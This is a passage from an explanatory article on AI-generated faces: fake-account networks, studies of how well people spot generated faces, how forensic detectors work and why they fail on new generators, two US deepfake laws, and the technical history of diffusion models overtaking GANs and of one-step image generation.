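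In December 2019 Facebook removed a much larger network of 610 accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts. Facebook linked the network to The BL, a media outlet it tied to the Epoch Media Group, which denied the connection. About 55 million accounts followed at least one of the pages. Researchers at Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that the network's fake profiles used dozens of GAN portraits to look like real people. The network also spent millions of dollars on advertising, so it is hard to say how much the invented faces added to its reach.

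Accounts with AI-generated profile pictures number in the thousands on X but make up a tiny share of the total. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) mentions more than 7,000 accounts on X that used AI-generated profile pictures and posted spam. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), Ricker and colleagues examined nearly 15 million profile pictures on X and classed 0.052%, or about 7,800, as generated.

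### Whether people can tell

In *AI-Synthesized Faces Are Indistinguishable from Real Faces and More Trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid tested whether people could distinguish 400 StyleGAN2 faces from 400 real ones. Each set had equal numbers of men and women, and of Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces. In the main experiment, 315 people each classified 128 faces and were right 48.2% of the time, slightly below chance. Another 219 people, who learned about common rendering errors beforehand and received feedback after every answer, were right 59.0% of the time.

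A third group of 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the generated faces slightly more trustworthy on average, at 4.82 compared with 4.48 for real ones.

According to Amy Dawel's laboratory at the Australian National University (ANU), results like these arise because a generator's faces tend towards the average of its training photographs, which makes them more symmetrical, better proportioned and more familiar than real ones. People take those qualities as signs of a real person and expect a fake to look odd. In an earlier study that used only White faces, the laboratory found that people judged generated faces to be human more often than they did real ones, an effect it called AI hyperrealism.

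If people already perceive the differences but misinterpret them, training could correct the error. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, tested this with 45 adults and faces from StyleGAN3, without telling participants what to look for. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, describes six blocks of 96 trials. In each trial, participants saw a face, learned whether it was real, and rated it on a quality such as symmetry, attractiveness or memorability. The training took about an hour.

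Oslobođenje's *Foto-detektivi* (2026) reports that in one of the tests, participants had to pick the generated face out of three. They averaged 41% before training and 81% afterwards, on faces that had not appeared in the training. Guessing alone gives 33%. If people guess whenever they don't recognise the fake, they recognised it 11.5% of the time before training and 71.5% afterwards, about a sixfold increase. Every participant improved, and their confidence began to track their accuracy. A control group took the test twice without training, which ruled out practice as the cause.

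A team at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the training online with new volunteers. The team's director, Jim Tanaka, told MacLaurin that accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent and that people also became faster (*Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*).

Training people to look for visible errors has worked less well. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* describes an experiment with 664 people, also using StyleGAN3 faces, that tested brief training on rendering mistakes such as strange hair or the wrong number of teeth. Even super-recognisers, people with exceptional ability to recognise faces, caught only 41% of the fakes without training and 64% with it.

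| Study | Faces | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | Correct answers, real or fake | 48.2% | 59.0% |
| University of Leeds, typical viewers | StyleGAN3 | Fakes caught | 31% | 51% |
| Dawel and colleagues | StyleGAN3 | Fake found among three faces | 41% | 81% |

The measures differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods exactly. Only the ANU study tested the same people before and after training; the other two compared separate groups.

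The Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) acknowledges that it is still unclear how long the benefit of the ANU method lasts and whether it extends to generators other than StyleGAN. Southampton's results are encouraging on the first question. Researchers there devised a 15-to-20-minute course that tells people outright which impressions mislead them, and tested it on more than 600 participants. Trainees' accuracy rose from below chance to above it, and they still performed better in a surprise test 20 days later.

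The second question matters more, since most new image generators are diffusion models. According to Ivory and Nightingale (2026), Alexis McGuire and colleagues compared real portraits, StyleGAN2 faces and faces from Adobe Firefly, a commercial diffusion model. Polskie Radio's *People trust AI-generated faces more than real ones, study finds* (2026) reports that 169 people classified 96 faces and were right 58.4% of the time. They mistook the diffusion faces for real ones less often than they did the older GAN faces. A separate group nevertheless rated the diffusion faces the most trustworthy and the real ones the least. McGuire and colleagues suggest that people judge realism and trustworthiness by different psychological mechanisms.

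One commercial model doesn't represent all diffusion models, and newer ones seem harder to spot. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults identify images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025. The study covered images in general, not only faces, but its results suggest that people have nearly lost the advantage they had over early diffusion models. Skill at spotting fake faces may not help people spot other fakes. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people beat chance on both faces and voices, but not through one general ability to detect fakes.

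### How detectors work, and why they fail on new generators

Detection software can use traces that people don't notice. One comes from upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a small grid of values into a bigger one. A common method inserts zeros between the existing values and then fills the gaps with a learned filter. A flat row of 4, 4, 4 becomes 4, 0, 4, 0, 4. If the filter adds exactly half of each neighbour, every gap fills to 4 and the row is flat again. If the learned fraction is 0.4, the gaps fill only to 3.2, leaving a faint ripple of 4, 3.2, 4, 3.2. Because the ripple repeats at a fixed spacing, the image's frequency spectrum, a chart of how strongly the image varies at each spacing, has bright spots that are rare in real photographs.

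The trace can even identify the generator. In *Do GANs Leave Artificial Fingerprints?*, Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2019) took many images from one GAN, removed the visible content from each with a noise filter, and averaged what was left. The averaging cancelled out random variation and left a stable pattern, much like the sensor noise that forensic examiners use to match a photograph to a camera. In *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, Yu, Davis and Fritz (2019) found that even a small change in training, such as a different random seed, gave a GAN a distinguishable fingerprint.

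StyleGAN portraits have a much simpler weakness. The software that prepared the training photographs placed everyone's eyes at nearly the same position, and the generator reproduced that alignment. If an investigator overlays several suspicious profile pictures, the eyes line up while the rest of the face blurs. The check is free, but cropping or rotating the picture defeats it, and it doesn't apply to generators trained on unaligned photographs.

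In *CNN-Generated Images Are Surprisingly Easy to Spot... for Now*, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a detector trained on one generator could recognize images from others. They trained a classifier on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from a progressive GAN, and blurred and compressed some of the images so that the classifier would not depend on the most fragile traces. They measured its average precision on generators it had not been trained on, where 100 is perfect and about 50 is chance on a balanced test. One version scored 98.5 on StyleGAN and 88.2 on BigGAN, but only 66.3 on face swaps. Face swaps are made with a different network and processed further when the new face is blended into a real frame, so traces of a GAN are a poor guide to detecting them.

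Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors That Generalize Across Generative Models*, found that a classifier trained in this way labelled almost all diffusion images as real. It had learned to label an image as fake only if it contained the traces left by one family of GANs. Diffusion images lack those traces, so they passed as real even when they had other flaws. Retraining on diffusion images helps, but the problem returns when a new kind of generator appears.

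Detectors showed the same drop in competitions and field tests. For the Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–2020, Facebook hired more than 3,000 actors and made over 100,000 clips, using shared-encoder swaps and GAN-based methods among others. More than 2,000 participants entered. The highest accuracy was 82.56% on the public test set, but 65.18% on a hidden set that included unfamiliar videos. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) instead collected fakes circulating online in 2024: 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. The performance of leading open-source detectors, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts.

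Compression and rescaling also make generated faces harder to detect (Rehman et al., 2025), and social networks do both to almost every upload. Deliberate changes can hinder detection far more. Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector with an AUC of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With full access to the detector, they reduced its AUC to 0.0005 by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, so it ranked nearly every fake as more authentic than the real images.

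One response is to look not for pixel traces but for the facial qualities that people learn to use. In the 2026 Southampton study, computer models trained on the same cues as the human trainees reached 94% accuracy. Compression has little effect on a face's symmetry or memorability, so these cues may prove more robust. Dawel and colleagues argue similarly, because they regard a pull towards the average as inherent to generative AI. This still needs testing on generators designed to produce irregular faces.

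Even a very accurate detector would raise many false alarms on a large platform, because real pictures vastly outnumber fake ones. If a detector caught every generated face among the profile pictures that Ricker and colleagues examined, but misidentified 1% of the real pictures as fake, it would wrongly flag about 150,000 genuine users, or 19 for every fake.

### Current tools and two US laws

As of 2026, diffusion models produce most invented images and many fake videos, including clips generated from only a written description. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) points out that the original face-swapping method needed separate training for every pair of people. Newer programs can take the identity from a single photograph of someone who was not in their training data. Some of them, such as SimSwap (2020), were trained with a discriminator, while others use diffusion. Autoencoders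 are still used too.

The harms have also spread beyond the first pornographic videos. In 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call in which, according to Oslobođenje, every other participant was a deepfake, including the supposed chief financial officer.

The first US federal law on the subject, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, became law in December 2020. It directed the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated and synthetic media, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support work on measurements and standards for examining GANs and their outputs. It funded no new programme and prohibited nothing. Its research provisions also covered other technologies that synthesise or manipulate content.

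The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including "digital forgeries" made with AI, other software or any other technological means. Prosecutors therefore don't have to show whether an autoencoder, a GAN or a diffusion model made the picture. The maximum prison sentence for publishing such an image is two years if it depicts an adult and three if it depicts a minor. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against those that don't.

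## 2020–2026: diffusion models overtake GANs

Diffusion models are trained using one network and a fixed target, which avoids the instability of training two networks against each other. They overtook the best GANs on ImageNet in 2021 and became the standard method for text-to-image generation in 2022. They generate images more slowly than GANs because removing the noise takes many steps, each a full pass through the network. Attempts to speed them up have brought back the discriminator as a component.

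### Predicting the noise

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a training procedure from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020). It repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training image x₀ and a random noise level t.
2. Draw Gaussian noise ε, one random number for each pixel value, and mix it with the image: x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε. The constant ā_t is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest.
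3. Give x_t and t to the network, which outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t).
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the squared error, ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖².

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise is 1 and ā_t is 0.64. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, the squared error is 0.01, and the implied clean pixel is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0.575.

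Generation starts from pure noise and works down through the noise levels. One common sampler estimates the clean image at each level, as above, then mixes the predicted noise back in at a slightly lower level. If the next ā is 0.81, the pixel in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.575 + 0.436 × 0.9 = 0.91. A single jump from pure noise to a clean image gives a blurry result, because many images could lie behind the noise and a model trained with squared error predicts their average, as in the early face swaps. Each small step rules out some of these images, so the next estimate is sharper.

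A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise that the program has just added to each training example, and this target stays the same however much the network improves. In a GAN, every update to the discriminator changes the generator's loss, so a change to the generator that lowered the loss a moment ago may now raise it.

*Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason. Suppose the latent numbers z and the data follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. A generator that outputs z and one that outputs −z both reproduce the data perfectly, so they get the same adversarial loss. With images there are infinitely many such solutions, and the generator can drift among them during training. In flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, the network predicts the direction from noise to image, and there is only one correct direction at each point.

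To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues gave the generator as many latent numbers as the image has values and added a loss term that penalises moving them, the average of ‖G(z) − z‖². In the bell-curve example this term is 0 for z and 4 for −z, so it favours z. They then trained a small GAN built from standard transformers, the type of network behind language models. After 20 passes through ImageNet, its FID without the new term was above 170 at every gradient penalty strength they tried. With the term, the best setting gave an FID of about 54. The term also biases the generator towards copying its input, so they faded it out during training. After 100 passes the FID was 8.5 with fading and 29.4 without.

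A fixed target also makes larger models easier to train. Diffusion transformers of different sizes can use the same training settings. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, however, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) found that when they enlarged only the networks, GAN training often diverged. They had to lower the learning rate in proportion to the network's width.

### The 2021 comparison on ImageNet

BigGAN-deep held the record on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels when Dhariwal and Nichol of OpenAI set out to beat it. They improved the diffusion network through a series of trials and added classifier guidance, which steers generation towards a chosen category. A separate classifier, trained on noisy images, computes how each pixel should change to make that category more probable, and every denoising step shifts the image in that direction.

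| Resolution | Model | Steps | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128×128 | BigGAN-deep | 1 | 6.02 | 0.35 |
| 128×128 | Guided diffusion | 250 | 2.97 | 0.59 |
| 128×128 | Guided diffusion | 25 | 5.98 | 0.51 |
| 256×256 | BigGAN-deep | 1 | 6.95 | 0.28 |
| 256×256 | Guided diffusion | 250 | 4.59 | 0.52 |
| 256×256 | Guided diffusion | 25 | 5.44 | 0.49 |
| 512×512 | BigGAN-deep | 1 | 8.43 | 0.29 |
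| 512×512 | Guided diffusion | 250 | 7.72 | 0.42 |
| 512×512 | Guided diffusion | 25 | 8.41 | 0.47 |

Dhariwal and Nichol recomputed BigGAN-deep's scores with their own code, so they differ slightly from the originals. Recall measures diversity as the share of real images that fall within the region of feature space that the generated images cover. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the region the real images cover, was higher for BigGAN-deep at all three resolutions. The diffusion model's advantage was therefore the variety of its samples, which included close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos and a tench with nobody holding it. BigGAN-deep's samples included none of these.

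The diffusion model needed guidance to beat the GAN at higher resolutions. Without it, the model's FID was 10.94 at 256×256 and 23.24 at 512×512. Like BigGAN's truncation trick, guidance trades diversity for quality. Raising its strength from 1 to 10 at 256×256 increased precision from 0.82 to 0.88 but cut recall from 0.52 to 0.32. On three single-subject datasets, the diffusion models beat the GANs without guidance, with FIDs of 1.90 on bedrooms (StyleGAN 2.35), 2.57 on horses (StyleGAN2 3.84) and 5.57 on cats (StyleGAN2 7.25), though they took 1,000 steps per image.

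The diffusion model roughly matched BigGAN-deep's FID and had much better recall with 25 passes through its network, but the GAN needed only one.

### Text-to-image systems and GigaGAN

In 2022, OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen and the openly available Stable Diffusion used diffusion to make pictures from written descriptions. A description can combine almost any objects, styles and settings, so a text-to-image model needs the broad coverage that GANs lacked.

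Stable Diffusion also reduced the computation needed for each step by using latent diffusion. An autoencoder compresses the image, the diffusion model works on the compressed version, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. This autoencoder compresses a 256×256 colour image from 196,608 values to 4,096.

GigaGAN (2023) was an attempt to scale GANs up to the same task with a large, intricate convolutional network. On ImageNet, a 569-million-parameter version reached an FID of 3.45 in one step, slightly better than the original latent diffusion model's 3.60, which took 500 passes (two for each of 250 steps). But a diffusion transformer had already reached 2.27. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, consider large text-to-image GANs competitive in sharpness and speed but behind diffusion in diversity and in how well prompts control the picture.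 Hyun and colleagues object that such projects tuned one big model for one task, which doesn't establish that GANs improve reliably with size.

### The case that researchers gave up on GANs too soon

Dhariwal and Nichol suspected in 2021 that GANs owed part of their lead to years of work on their network designs. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues point out that diffusion models had since adopted newer designs, while StyleGAN's underlying network still resembled DCGAN from 2015. They blame this partly on unstable training, which made researchers reluctant to change the design, and they built a simpler GAN, R3GAN, to test whether a better loss would fix the instability.

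A classic discriminator only has to separate real images from fakes. The generator can then succeed by moving every fake just past the boundary, even if the fakes all end up alike. R3GAN uses a paired loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2018 and which compares each fake with a real image:

L = E[log(1 + e^(−(D(x) − D(G(z)))))]

Here, D is a score that can take any value. The discriminator lowers L by scoring the real image above the fake, and the generator raises L by closing or reversing the gap. The loss is 0.693 when the scores are equal and 0.127 when the real image scores 2 higher. Because fakes are compared with real images of every kind, the generator can no longer succeed just by getting them past one shared boundary.

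Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the paired loss can circle without converging, even though the loss has no local minimum in which the generator omits part of the data. They therefore added two gradient penalties. R1 penalizes the discriminator's gradient at real images, and R2 penalizes it at generated ones. In theory, either is enough for convergence near the equilibrium. But the generator is far from equilibrium early in training, and a discriminator that is flat around real images can still be extremely steep around generated ones.

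They tested the combinations on images of stacked handwritten digits, which form 1,000 equally common kinds. With R1 alone, training diverged early with both the classic and the paired loss. With both penalties, training was stable with either loss. The generator then produced all 1,000 kinds with the paired loss but only 693 with the classic one. Since both runs used the same penalties, the pairing accounts for the difference. The test used a small network and simple images, so it is weak evidence of how much variety a GAN would lose on photographs.

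On FFHQ faces at 256×256 pixels, most of the improvement came from the network. Huang and colleagues stripped StyleGAN2 of its special features, which raised its FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered the FID to 11.65, and a modern convolutional design lowered it further to 7.05. After full training, R3GAN scored 2.75, compared with 3.78 for a StyleGAN2 of the same capacity. The loss mattered mainly because it kept training stable while they replaced the network.

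Transformers improved GANs further. The GAT model from "Scalable GANs with Transformers" reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256×256 in one step. The same three researchers, Hyun, Lee and Heo, then found a flaw in a common training method, in which the discriminator also judges intermediate images from earlier layers of the generator. Their *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) reports that each intermediate image can look realistic yet belong to a different picture. The difference between an intermediate image and the final one often exceeded 80% of the final image's magnitude, so later layers were redrawing the picture instead of refining it.

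Their new model, CAT, adds a penalty for this difference. In a small version, the penalty lowered the FID from 5.43 to 4.06. The largest version, with 960 million parameters, reached 1.56 in a single step. The best multi-step diffusion model in their comparison scored 1.13 but used 500 passes through its network.

These scores depend on components that others had already trained. CAT and GAT both work on images compressed by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and train their discriminators with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. The diffusion model that scored 1.13 also relies on pretrained image features. Adversarial flow models don't use a frozen feature network, but they do use the same autoencoder and a separately trained classifier for guidance. They reached 2.38 in one step, and 1.94 with a generator 112 layers deep.

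FID is a weak measure of image quality at this level. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to match real images in DINOv2's feature space alone. Its distance from real data in that space fell from 1.81 to 1.01, on a scale where real images score 1.00. The generated lizards became hard to tell from photographs, but the typewriters still had impossible keyboards. FID relies on the Inception-v3 classifier, which gives a cruder measure than DINOv2, and another team obtained an FID of 0.72 by optimising the Fréchet distance directly.

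Rankings can also change with the features used. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models by FID and by the average distance in five feature spaces. JiT, a multi-step diffusion model, had a slightly worse FID than the one-step model Drifting-B (1.88 against 1.74) but a much better average (8.69 against 15.30). CAT's FID is good evidence that a GAN can be competitive on ImageNet, but the 0.43 gap between it and the best diffusion model doesn't measure how different their pictures would look to a person.

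### Adversarial training inside diffusion systems

Latent diffusion models have used adversarial training from the start. Developers train the autoencoder partly against a discriminator that evaluates small patches of the image, which keeps the reconstructions sharp, as Lin and colleagues explain in their paper on pixel diffusion. The diffusion model generates a compressed representation of the image, and the autoencoder's decoder, trained partly as a GAN generator, converts it into pixels.

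The other established use is distillation, which trains a fast model to do what a slow diffusion model can. A one-step student trained to match its teacher's outputs by squared error tends to produce blurry pictures, for the same reason that diffusion needs many steps. A discriminator penalises blur directly, and the student can start from the teacher's weights, so it has already learned what images look like before adversarial training begins.

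Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, applied this idea to video. Their method, APT, first distils a diffusion model with eight billion parameters into a one-step generator with blurry output, because adversarial training collapsed without this step. It then trains the generator on real videos against a discriminator of equal size. The R1 penalty requires a second round of differentiation, which the software for such large models didn't support. Instead, they added a little noise to each real example and penalised any change in the discriminator's score, which has a similar effect because the score changes more where its slope is steep. Training also collapsed without this penalty.

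The resulting model makes two seconds of 1280×720 video in one step, which takes two seconds on a single H100 processor, not counting the text encoder and decoder. Human raters compared its videos with those the original model made in 25 steps. They preferred the one-step model's visual fidelity by a net 10.4 percentage points, but preferred the original's structure, such as the correctness of bodies and objects, by 38.5 points. The team suspects that a single pass lacks the capacity to switch sharply between different kinds of content.

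Most one-step image generators combine a discriminator with other losses and several training stages. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) uses only an adversarial loss. Its discriminator takes image features from a frozen network, DINOv3, and mixes them at random so that it can't depend on a few of them. Earlier methods chose this mixture once and kept it, and Li and colleagues found that doing so made image quality worse late in training. The discriminator scored real images about 5 points above fakes with its usual mixture, but the gap fell to about zero with a new one. It had learned to detect fakes only with the mixture it was trained on, and the generator had adapted to that mixture.

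Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps lowered the FID from 14.54 to 12.08, and a stricter form of R1 lowered it to 11.03. SDXL, the diffusion model the generator started from, scored 19.29. These scores are for images made from 10,000 captions and can't be compared with ImageNet scores. They also don't track what people like. The rival Hyper-SDXL had the worst FID in the comparison, 33.66, but the highest scores from two models that predict human preferences, probably in part because its training included a reward. On a second base model, SD3.5-M, ROAD again had the best FID but trailed four-step rivals on preference scores.

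Two recent projects use a discriminator to improve quality without changing the number of steps. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a finished flow-matching model for ten more passes through ImageNet with an adversarial loss. Its FID without guidance fell from 8.26 to 3.63, while ten more passes of ordinary training worsened it slightly, to 8.64. With guidance, which most users would apply, the best score improved less, from 2.06 to 1.53.

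Lin, Zhang and colleagues used a discriminator to restore fine texture in pixel diffusion models, which generate pixels directly. One model's FID fell from 33.27 to 28.59 and its recall rose from 0.361 to 0.406, so the pictures became sharper without losing variety. An ordinary sharpening filter, tuned to add the same amount of fine detail, lowered FID only to 32.3. The method had no comparable benefit for two latent diffusion models, because a frozen decoder produces their final pixels and limits how much fine detail they can change.

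### One-step generation without a discriminator

By late 2026 the best one-step scores on ImageNet no longer came from GANs. Park and colleagues train their Priming Model in two stages. The network first learns to clean up images at a fixed level of 80% noise. It then learns to generate images from pure noise in one step, as training moves them closer to real images in the feature spaces of two frozen networks. For each batch, an algorithm matches generated images with real ones to minimize the total distance between them, and that total is the loss. The largest version, with 405 million parameters, reached an FID of 1.19, better than CAT's score, with fewer than half as many parameters as CAT.

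Feng and colleagues use a loss that pulls the features of generated images towards those of real images and pushes generated images apart from each other. Salimans and colleagues had blamed mode collapse on the lack of such a push between outputs. The loss is based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure older than GANs, but early generators trained with it produced unconvincing images. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to better feature networks and much larger batches, each with more than 2,000 generated images.

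Both methods keep the GAN's central idea of comparing whole collections of images through a neural network, but they freeze that network. Training is then no longer a game, so the circling and the overly accurate discriminator disappear. But a generator can learn to produce flaws that a fixed network doesn't detect, as the typewriters showed. "Continuous Adversarial Flow Models" gives this as a reason to keep a discriminator, which can learn to recognise each new flaw.

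Feng and colleagues instead compare images through ten frozen networks at once and give more weight to whichever is hardest to satisfy. They used this method to turn FLUX.2 [klein], a four-step text-to-image model, into a one-step model in about 90 GPU-hours. The one-step model followed prompts more accurately than the original, scoring 0.826 against 0.794 on the GenEval benchmark, and scored slightly higher on a predictor of human preference.
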